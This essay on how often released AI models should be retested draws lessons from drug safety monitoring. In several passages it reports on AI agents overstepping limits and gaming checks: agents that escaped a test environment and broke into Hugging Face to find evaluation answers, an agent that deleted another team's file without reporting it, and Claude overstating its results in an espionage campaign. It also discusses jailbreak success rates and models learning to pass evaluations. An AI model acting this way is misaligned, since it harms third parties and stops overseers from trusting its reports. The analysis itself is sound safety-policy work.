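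## What happens to models in use

People use a released model between scheduled tests and trials, and monitoring that use can reveal changes that nobody anticipated when setting the schedule. Some of these changes come from the developer, which can alter a model or its safeguards without renaming the product.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. This drop does not establish a loss of ability, because the June version had started to add formatting marks around its code and the researchers had not checked whether the code inside was correct. A change in refusals mattered more for safety. One well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, got an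 answer from the March version 78% of the time and from the June version 31% of the time.

Two company post-mortems from 2025 explain how unwanted changes get past a developer's own tests. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said its evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

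Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from that September, describes faults in the servers. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults made the model's answers worse without making it more dangerous, but a tester who reached a faulty server would have recorded too low a score. A rule requiring a retest of every new checkpoint would not have applied, because the weights had not changed.

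Outsiders can look for hidden changes by sending the same tasks to the same model name every month. Large changes are fairly cheap to find. If Larch's success rate rose from 25% to 40%, about 150 attempts on each date would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Each round would cost $1,500 if each attempt cost $10, the average for AISI's long cyber attempts. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%, each date would need about 1,250 attempts, costing $12,500.

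Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap that August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company then revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low".

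Repeating a capability test would not have exposed this gap, because the model's abilities were the same with the filters on or off. The fault was hidden, like the one in a standby generator, but someone can check for it cheaply by sending a forbidden request through each route to the model and seeing whether it gets an answer. If a check cost $100 and the expected loss rate were Larch's $4,000 a month, the square-root rule would give an interval of about a week between checks.

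### Models that keep learning

All of these models had fixed weights between updates. A model capable of continual learning would change its weights while people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes this from chatbot memory features, which look up stored notes without changing the weights. A developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

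Suppose Larch learned every night from its customers' corrections. Security researchers who discussed software flaws with it would unintentionally make it better at exploiting them. Most users who argue with a refusal are honest, so Larch might also learn that dropping the refusal pleases people. By February, no customer would be using the weights tested in January. If each customer's copy learned separately, there would also be no single version of Larch to test.

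A shorter interval would help only if the developer knew how fast Larch could change, and that would depend on what customers taught it. The Initiative suggests drift bounds, which limit how far a model may move from its tested state and trigger re-evaluation when it goes further. Larch's developer could run a few practice networks every night and order a full test if the score rose. A limit on the change in the weights would be less informative, because even a small change might remove refusals.

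The Initiative also warns that a model that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them. The developer could avoid this by testing a copy of the model and then discarding the copy. In January 2026, the Initiative judged that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale and was still fairly far off.

### How Anthropic reached its threshold for faster research

A developer can also misjudge a risk because its evidence is weak or out of date. The fullest public record of this concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress.

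METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence months earlier. Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it based its February 2026 assessment mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress.

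Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It gave METR a more detailed private version, in which the central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

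*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The table combines those filings with the dates of METR's work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR gains access to Anthropic's internal data |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
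| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

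Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

METR based its finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on internal data and about 15 interviews, and did not try the unreleased models itself. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current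 acceleration to AI assistance.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November some outsiders were more certain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

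Outsiders cannot settle the question because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

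A shorter reporting interval would probably have changed little, because Anthropic already had the figures behind the 1.97 in August and published newer estimates without waiting for the next risk report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report. It also cites a speed-up of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model.

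A change of pace also takes time to detect. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises by one point a month and then starts rising by two, and each score could be wrong by three points. After one month the models are one point ahead of the old trend, which could easily be an error. After six months they are six points ahead, which is more than the possible error in a score. Weekly tests could reduce the error in each score, but they would not make the gap grow faster.

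A trigger with a lower alarm level would have helped more. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. The August figures would have set off an alarm at 1.5, nearly three months before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. That might have been a false alarm, since METR's estimate was only 1.4 with other companies' models included. The extra warning would have been useful only if Anthropic had a response ready. Its policy describes plans such as recording all critical AI development work, but on 10 November the company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

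Better evidence would have helped outsiders most, and much of it already existed. METR suggested that calling the August result "roughly two" would have informed readers better than calling it less than two. METR's review came out twelve weeks after the report. If METR had reviewed the private version before publication, readers could have seen both judgements in August. Public benchmark scores were a poor substitute, because the acceleration was much clearer when METR included unreleased models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. For the risk of automated research, that date is a better starting point than public release, because a model can speed up the company's work months before customers see it.

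METR did not measure whether any released model had become more capable, so its finding matters for released models mainly when a developer bases their re-evaluation schedule on how fast frontier models are improving. If the 4.2-month doubling time for software tasks halved, the buffer rule's limit would drop from 3.2 months to 1.1.

### Reports of misuse as triggers

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

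That would be a good reason for Larch's developer to reassess the risk, because more people are now trying to misuse models. It would be a weaker reason to retest Larch, because the attackers may be using other models or doing things Larch could already do at release. The developer would first need to search its own records for signs of the same methods.

Reports from developers are often more specific. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The attackers connected the model to ordinary hacking tools and divided each attack into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed results it had not achieved. In effect, the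 attackers had built a scaffold and tried it on real targets. A developer that discovers such a scaffold can rebuild it, run it on practice networks, and find out whether its last test used a weaker one.

A developer's own tests can also produce an incident. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Such an incident is evidence about what the agents will do as well as what they can do, so the developer has reason to repeat its autonomy tests along with its cyber tests.

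How far such reports can replace scheduled tests depends on how soon they arrive. Let D be the average number of months from the start of the danger to the first report, and T the number of months between tests. If a report is equally likely to come in any month, and every test works, the danger goes unnoticed for this many months on average:

D − (D²/T)(1 − e^(−T/D))

The table applies this to Larch's five-month interval. The delays are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic.

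| Risk | Average wait for a report | Unnoticed, with tests | Unnoticed, without tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 month | 0.8 months | 1 month |
| Biology | 24 months | 2.3 months | 24 months |

If the developer stopped testing, a cyber danger would go unnoticed for about six days longer and a biological danger for almost two years longer.

Cyberattacks produce reports quickly because they have victims. A company finds its files encrypted, investigators examine its network, and the developer can look for matching activity in its records. Someone planning a biological attack may leave no evidence outside a private laboratory until people fall ill. Before then, the model's conversations may be the only trace, and the contractor chats show that a developer can fail to screen some conversations for eleven months. If the person uses a downloaded model, the developer never sees the conversations.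 Persuasion falls between the two because investigators can find a network of fake accounts but cannot easily tell whose opinions it changed.

Even in cyber, a count of attacks is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month with Larch, 4% succeed, and investigators trace a quarter of the successes to the model. The developer hears of 10 attacks. If it hears of 20 the next month, Larch may have become twice as effective, but criminals may instead have made twice as many attempts, or investigators may have become twice as good at tracing attacks to it. A retest can separate the first explanation from the other two.

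Under-reporting also makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. Suppose Larch's developer hears of no misuse for a year. If it would learn of half of all cases, it can be 95% confident that there are fewer than one every two months. If it would learn of only 5%, it can be equally confident only that there are fewer than five a month. That limit is not reassuring in biology, where a single case could be catastrophic.

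### Continuous public testing

The number of attempts is known in a public test, unlike in a misuse report. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, runs new models on them, and keeps the questions private so developers cannot train on them.

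Most of the published results concern safeguards and behaviour, not the limit of a model's abilities. For biological and chemical weapons, Gray Swan measures how often a jailbreak works on a single attempt. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.9% in biology and 1.4% in chemistry. At 2.9%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, unless the developer noticed and closed the account. A successful jailbreak also does not show how useful the answer would be in a laboratory.

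For loss of control, Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures can help in choosing between models, but an agent that rarely cheats could still be highly capable of escaping control.

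The tracker follows new releases, so it does not yet measure elicitation drift. Gray Swan already has most of what it would need to do so. It runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If Gray Swan saved the best new attacks each quarter and tried them on a model from the year before, it could see how much easier the model had become to misuse. It would also have to rerun the old attacks, because a change in their success rate would suggest that the developer had altered the model or its safeguards. A gain that came only from the new attacks would be drift.

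Competitors and criminals can only find weaknesses that somebody thinks to try. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. If a model needs tens of millions of tokens to complete an attack, as with The Last Ones, a tracker with a smaller budget will also miss the ability, and misuse reports will not reveal it until an attacker spends that much on a real network. A developer can find out earlier by paying for the tokens in a scheduled test.

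## What drug safety monitoring shows about fixed and tailored schedules

Drug regulators have long had to decide how often to re-examine a product that has passed its tests. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a reaction that harms one person in 10,000, or one that affects only people who also take another medicine. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval, which is called pharmacovigilance. In 2012 the European Union replaced a standard reporting schedule with a separate interval for each active substance, and in 2016 the United States dropped a fixed safety review. Regulators now have years of experience with both kinds of schedule, although neither change was a controlled experiment.

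### Europe's default schedule and the list that overrides it

Most companies that sell a new medicine in the EU have to send regulators periodic safety reports. In each report, the company weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks using all available data, and includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended, sets a default schedule of one report every six months for the first two years on the market, one a year for the next two, and one every three years after that. A medicine on sale for ten years would need eight reports, half of them in the first two years.

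This was the standard scheme until 2012, according to Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator, then began publishing a list of EU reference dates, which gives each active substance its own reporting frequency and data cut-off date. The agency's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019) explains that the list is legally binding and overrules the standard scheme. Companies that sell the same substance report on it at the same time, so regulators can assess all their data together. The standard scheme still applies to some medicines, such as those authorised in only one country, unless the authorisation sets another frequency.

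Regulators tend to choose a shorter interval when a medicine is new and they have little safety data on it, when the company gets approval for a new use, or when children, pregnant women or other poorly studied groups are likely to take it. They also consider the potential for misuse, overdose and dependency, how many people take the medicine, and any new information on risks or benefits that could affect public health.

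These criteria produce very different intervals. A newly authorised product with a new active substance gets a six-month cycle. When regulators drew up the list in 2012, they gave 1,880 of its 3,349 entries an interval of 13 years. Most of these were long-used medicines without safety problems that needed frequent review. The list can even require separate reports for two forms of one substance, such as creams and tablets.

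Thirteen years is 26 times as long as six months. Under the square-root rule, if every review cost the same, intervals with that ratio would be right for two products whose expected losses differed by a factor of 26², or 676. A gap that wide is conceivable between a new cancer drug and a remedy people have taken for fifty years. In the earlier example of cyber and biology tests with shared set-up, separate schedules brought little benefit when the risks differed by a factor of four or less. Europe's list therefore supports separate intervals for AI mainly where the risks differ by much more than that.

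The list also sets intervals by product rather than by type of harm. Each report on a substance covers the heart, the liver and everything else. The closest AI equivalent would be to retest Larch every six months and a much older, weaker model every three years, covering all four risk domains each time. The European record therefore does not directly show whether cyber and biology should be tested on separate dates.

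### Keeping 3,000 intervals up to date

Long intervals also bunched assessments together. In February 2022, the list still had 1,188 entries with a 13-year interval, all with a cut-off date in 2025. Regulators expected about 868 other assessments in a typical year, so these entries would have more than doubled their workload.

To spread the work out, Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agency, built a statistical model that calculates an interval for each substance. They asked officials from 16 national authorities which kinds of safety data mattered, then had them propose intervals for 45 substances. They fitted the model to predict these proposals from the data. The age of the substance had the most influence. The interval was about five months shorter if a safety concern had required regulatory action in the past three years. The researchers then used the model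 to propose intervals for another 118 substances, and at least 14 of the 16 countries that responded agreed with each one.

Applied to 1,132 of the postponed substances, the model gave 77% of them a cycle of nine to ten years. Returning these substances to the three-year default would have given regulators about 377 extra assessments a year, an increase of 43%. With an average cycle of nine and a half years, the increase is about 119 a year, or 14%.

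The model reproduces the officials' judgement, so their agreement with its proposals does not show that the intervals are safe. To find out, researchers would have to check whether substances with long intervals had more harms that regulators discovered late. Staff capacity also influenced the result. The regulators chose a plan that allows about 1,000 assessments a year and reaches the last postponed substance in 2038. If they had kept to 868 a year, some substances would still have been waiting in 2100.

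An AI developer with a dozen released models and four risk domains would have only 48 intervals to maintain, which it could manage without a statistical model. But if it gave all its older models the same long interval from the same date, their retests would fall due at the same time. Staggering the first retests would avoid this.

The European list changes slowly by AI standards. The agency updates it every month, but the European Medicines Agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a change takes effect only six months after publication. That delay matters little for a substance on a nine-year cycle, but it could use up Larch's whole safety buffer. In urgent cases, regulators avoid the delay by demanding a report at any time. The assessment then allows up to 60 days for a first draft, 30 for comments and 15 for revisions, before a committee considers it at its next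 meeting.

### The fixed review that the United States dropped

US federal regulations (eCFR) also require companies to report a drug's side effects less often over time, every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can extend the quarterly period or reinstate it, for example after approving a major change to the product. If a reaction is both serious and unexpected, the company must send a separate alert within 15 days. The rules therefore combine a fixed schedule with adjustments for individual products and alerts triggered by specific events.

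In 2007 Congress also required the FDA itself to analyse all the reports on a new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The 21st Century Cures Act ended this requirement in December 2016. The FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* gives three reasons: the reviews largely repeated monitoring that the agency already did, they used staff inefficiently, and they left too little flexibility to concentrate on riskier products.

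The threshold of 10,000 users was a particular weakness. A rare-disease drug that gained 100 patients a month would have taken more than eight years to reach it, and many such drugs never did. Retesting AI models only after they reached a certain number of users would leave a similar gap, because a single capable user can carry out an attack.

The best evidence on scheduled reviews comes from *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses* (Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues, 2016). Of 458 newly approved products, 300 had received a scheduled review. For 11 of the 300, or just under 4%, the review found a new safety concern that led to a change in the label, the official instructions for doctors and patients. The whole group of products had 713 safety-related label changes, less than 2% of which came from scheduled reviews.

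The FDA was studying its own work and may have welcomed a reason to drop the duty. An earlier pilot of such reviews looked more productive. SRA's *NME postmarketing safety reviews are labour-intensive, US FDA finds* reports that the agency reviewed five new drugs and identified 22 safety issues to follow up. But such issues may turn out to need no action, and the pilot took more than 1,000 staff hours, or about 200 per review. If each of the 300 scheduled reviews took that long, the agency spent about 5,500 hours for every product whose label changed, which is roughly three years of work for one person.

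Congress required the FDA to publish its methods for monitoring drugs, and the companies' own reporting deadlines stayed in place. The agency's best practices for monitoring medicines (FDA, 2024) set out how often staff should generally review incoming reports.

| Product | New reports | All reports since approval |
|---|---|---|
| New types of drug, and new uses or forms that raise safety concerns, for three years | Every week | Whenever the company's periodic report arrives |
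| The same products after three years, nonprescription drugs and most others | Every week, for selected harms only | At least once a year |
| Homeopathic products and medicines that pharmacists mix to order | Every week | No interval given |

The first row works like the nested schedule for cyber and biology tests. Staff make a quick check every week and a fuller one less often, timed to coincide with the company's report to save effort. After three years, the weekly check covers only the harms staff have decided to watch, while the yearly check still covers everything.

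The FDA replaced one rigid interval with several published ones, whereas Google's revised safety framework gives no interval for retesting. Outsiders can still check whether the FDA follows its table, although the table is guidance for staff and allows exceptions.

American rules set a schedule for an individual harm when a drug's risk is so serious that a warning on the label is not enough. The FDA can then require a special safety programme, such as one that restricts who may prescribe the drug. The programme generally needs an assessment after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, though the FDA can set a different frequency for the last. These assessments check whether a safeguard works, so the AI equivalent would be a regular check on a filter for biology questions rather than a repeat of the biology test.

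### Finding signals between reports

In the weekly and yearly checks, staff look for signals. A signal is information that suggests a medicine may cause a harm nobody had linked to it, or a known harm in a new way, and that is strong enough to be worth investigating. Staff read individual reports and use statistics to find medicines with an unusually large share of reports about one reaction.

The simplest such statistic is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database contains these reports on an invented medicine, drug A:

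| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 4% of the reports on drug A and 1% of the reports on other drugs:

ratio = (20/500) ÷ (1,000/100,000) = 4

If drug A were typical, its 500 reports would include about five liver injuries instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. With 2 liver injuries in 50 reports, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 1 to 16. A regulator often has to wait for more reports before the ratio is precise enough to be useful.

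The ratio is calculated only from reports, so it does not measure how many patients a medicine harms. If a news story about headaches prompted 500 extra reports on drug A, none about the liver, liver injuries would fall to 2% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the drug is as dangerous to the liver as before. The FDA warns its staff that a normal ratio does not rule out a problem and that a high one does not prove the drug is the cause. It advises them to accept weaker statistical evidence when the reaction is serious or the drug is new.

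An AI developer could use the same calculation to decide which test to bring forward. Suppose 15 of the 50 misuse reports involving Larch concern network break-ins, compared with 200 of 2,000 reports on other models. The ratio of the two proportions is 3. Larch's developer could repeat its cyber tests early and keep the biology tests on schedule, without estimating how fast either ability was growing. The ratio might be high only because Larch is a coding assistant and has more users who can program, but a cyber test would be an easy way to find out.

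This only works if someone collects reports on many models in one place. The FDA has such a database for medicines, and in March 2026 it launched a new one to replace several separate systems, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. Every quarter the agency publishes the potential signals it is investigating and warns that a listed drug may turn out to be harmless. The EU's AI Office could do something similar with the serious incidents that developers report to it.

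Whoever files a report also has to name the right product. Patients who take a generic copy of a medicine often report a reaction under the original brand name, so the FDA may not know whose product was involved. A company whose network has been attacked is in a worse position, because it may have no way to tell which AI model the attackers used, or whether they used one.

### How long problems take to appear

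In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a library's summary of the study, 71 of the drugs (32%) later had a significant safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most prominent kind, or a public safety announcement. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval, and a quarter came more than six years after.

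This fits poorly with schedules that slow down as a product ages. Europe's default is to require reports only every three years once a medicine has been on sale for four years, so about half of these events would have fallen in the slowest period. In the United States, reports are quarterly for the first three years, and more than half of the events came after that. However, the events are dated by when the FDA acted, and the first evidence of a problem may have appeared much earlier. A slow schedule also does less damage if serious reactions trigger an alert within 15 days.

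The FDA may now act sooner in some cases. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), studied 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and compared those approved before and after the 2007 law took effect. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the typical wait for the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Across all the drugs, the difference in time to a first action could have been due to chance. The shorter wait is close to the timing of the 18-month review, but the review may not be the reason for the drop. The law also gave the FDA new powers, such as requiring further studies, and Sekine and colleagues traced few label changes to the reviews.

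The 1.8 years cannot be compared with the 4.2 years in the earlier study, because Doernberg and colleagues excluded every action after the fifth year when calculating the 1.8-year figure. Studies also differ in what they count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action, more than twice the share that Downing and colleagues found, but most of those actions were ordinary additions to label warnings. By Downing and colleagues' stricter definition, the figure would be at most 12 of 52, or 23%.

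Some of the delay was predictable at approval. Downing and colleagues found about 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs that had received accelerated approval, which relies on earlier and less complete evidence, and 1.9 times as many among drugs approved just before an official deadline. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development for serious diseases, had their first safety action in about a tenth of the time. That estimate is imprecise, and such drugs may get closer attention or go to sicker patients. Even so, these results support tailoring the first interval, with earlier checks for products that had less testing.

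An AI developer could apply this immediately, since it knows how thorough its release tests were. A model that outside testers examined for only a few days could have its first full retest after two months, and one they examined for two months could have its first retest later. This would mainly help close the initial gap.

Drugs for rare diseases went about eight times as long as other drugs before their first safety action. They may be safer, but fewer patients take them, so a rare reaction takes longer to appear and regulators receive fewer reports. A developer should likewise be careful about concluding that a little-used model is safe because it has had no incidents.

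### What the scheduled reports found

Europe's periodic reports look far more productive than the American reviews. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (2012) examined regulators' assessments of 70 reports on biological medicines, which are made from living cells or other natural material. Of these reports, 39% had an identified safety concern, such as one that required a change to the official product information, and 33% had a new potential concern. Apart from two products that were already suspended, regulators did not conclude that any product's risks had come to outweigh its benefits.

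The gap between 39% and the 4% for American reviews is partly because the studies counted different things. Sekine and colleagues counted only concerns that the scheduled review discovered. A European report includes everything the company knows, including problems it may have found months earlier by other means. The deadline still has some value then, because the company has to draw conclusions from its evidence and send them to someone who can act. But the 39% figure is much weaker evidence that a fixed date uncovers harms that continuous monitoring would miss.

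Reports that came five to ten years after authorisation led to changes in product information most often. This doesn't necessarily mean that older medicines need reviewing as often as new ones, because their reports cover longer periods. Problems have six times as long to accumulate over a three-year report as over a six-month one. If 10% of six-month reports and 40% of three-year reports led to a change, the yearly rate would be lower for the older medicines, at about 13% compared with 20% for the newer ones.

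Anthropic's Risk Reports and the six-monthly updates under the EU code resemble these documents. If AI follows the same pattern as drugs, such deadlines will help make companies explain what they already know, but will reveal few new dangers unless somebody has run new tests.

### Where models differ from medicines

The American reviews were redundant because they covered reports that FDA staff had already been reading. Retesting an AI model, by contrast, produces new evidence and may reveal an ability that appears in no incident report. The 2016 repeal is therefore a poor argument against requiring a company to retest, though it does support not making one re-analyse old results every six months.

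To look for a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, a drug regulator would need a trial with tens of thousands of people, so it waits for reports from ordinary use. AI developers have less excuse for relying on reports for cyber risks, because automated tests are cheap. Biological risks are more like drug risks, because the best evidence comes from slow, expensive trials with people.

Medicines also become better understood over time, which may not be true of models. If n people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, provided that doctors would have recognised and reported every case. This limit falls from 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 patients to 3 in 100,000 after 100,000, because the drug acts on each new patient much as it did on earlier ones. This is the main reason for checking old medicines less often,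 and it explains why the age of a substance is the main factor in the European model.

For Larch, the same calculation would hold only as long as people's methods didn't change. Suppose outsiders make 10,000 attempts to get Larch through a certain kind of network defence and none succeeds. The developer can be confident that the success rate of those methods is below 3 in 10,000. If somebody then publishes a better scaffold, the old attempts provide almost no evidence about its success rate. Experience with a model can reduce uncertainty about how capable it was at release, but elicitation drift adds new uncertainty. Re-evaluating Larch less often as it ages would be safe only if there were evidence that its drift was slowing too.

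Drug regulators also deal with products that change, though the parallel with AI is only partial. Biological medicines can vary between batches, so FDA staff analyse reports by batch number when they suspect a manufacturing fault. An AI developer could similarly record the exact checkpoint and scaffold in every incident report. European and American regulators also treat a new use for an old drug, which resembles connecting Larch to new tools, as a reason for closer monitoring. These changes to drugs usually go through a company or a regulator, but a stranger can write a scaffold for Larch without telling anyone.

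Medicines are also misused. The FDA tells its staff to look for abuse and other deliberate departures from the label, and in Europe a substance's potential for dependency can shorten its interval. But a patient who suffers a side effect usually wants help and tells a doctor, who has no reason to hide it. A criminal who has found a way to use Larch benefits from keeping it secret, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. Reports are therefore less complete for AI than for drugs, so a developer has more need of tests on fixed dates, which do not depend on anyone coming forward.

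Drug and AI schedules also differ in who approves changes. In Europe, a committee of regulators approves changes to a substance's interval. A company can ask for a longer one only to protect public health, avoid duplicate assessments or match the schedule in other countries. It cannot cite its own workload, although the regulators considered theirs when they spread out the postponed reviews. Anthropic needed no outside approval when it lengthened its testing interval to relieve its own teams. Tailored intervals for AI would be easier to trust if developers needed outside agreement to lengthen them but could shorten them at any time.
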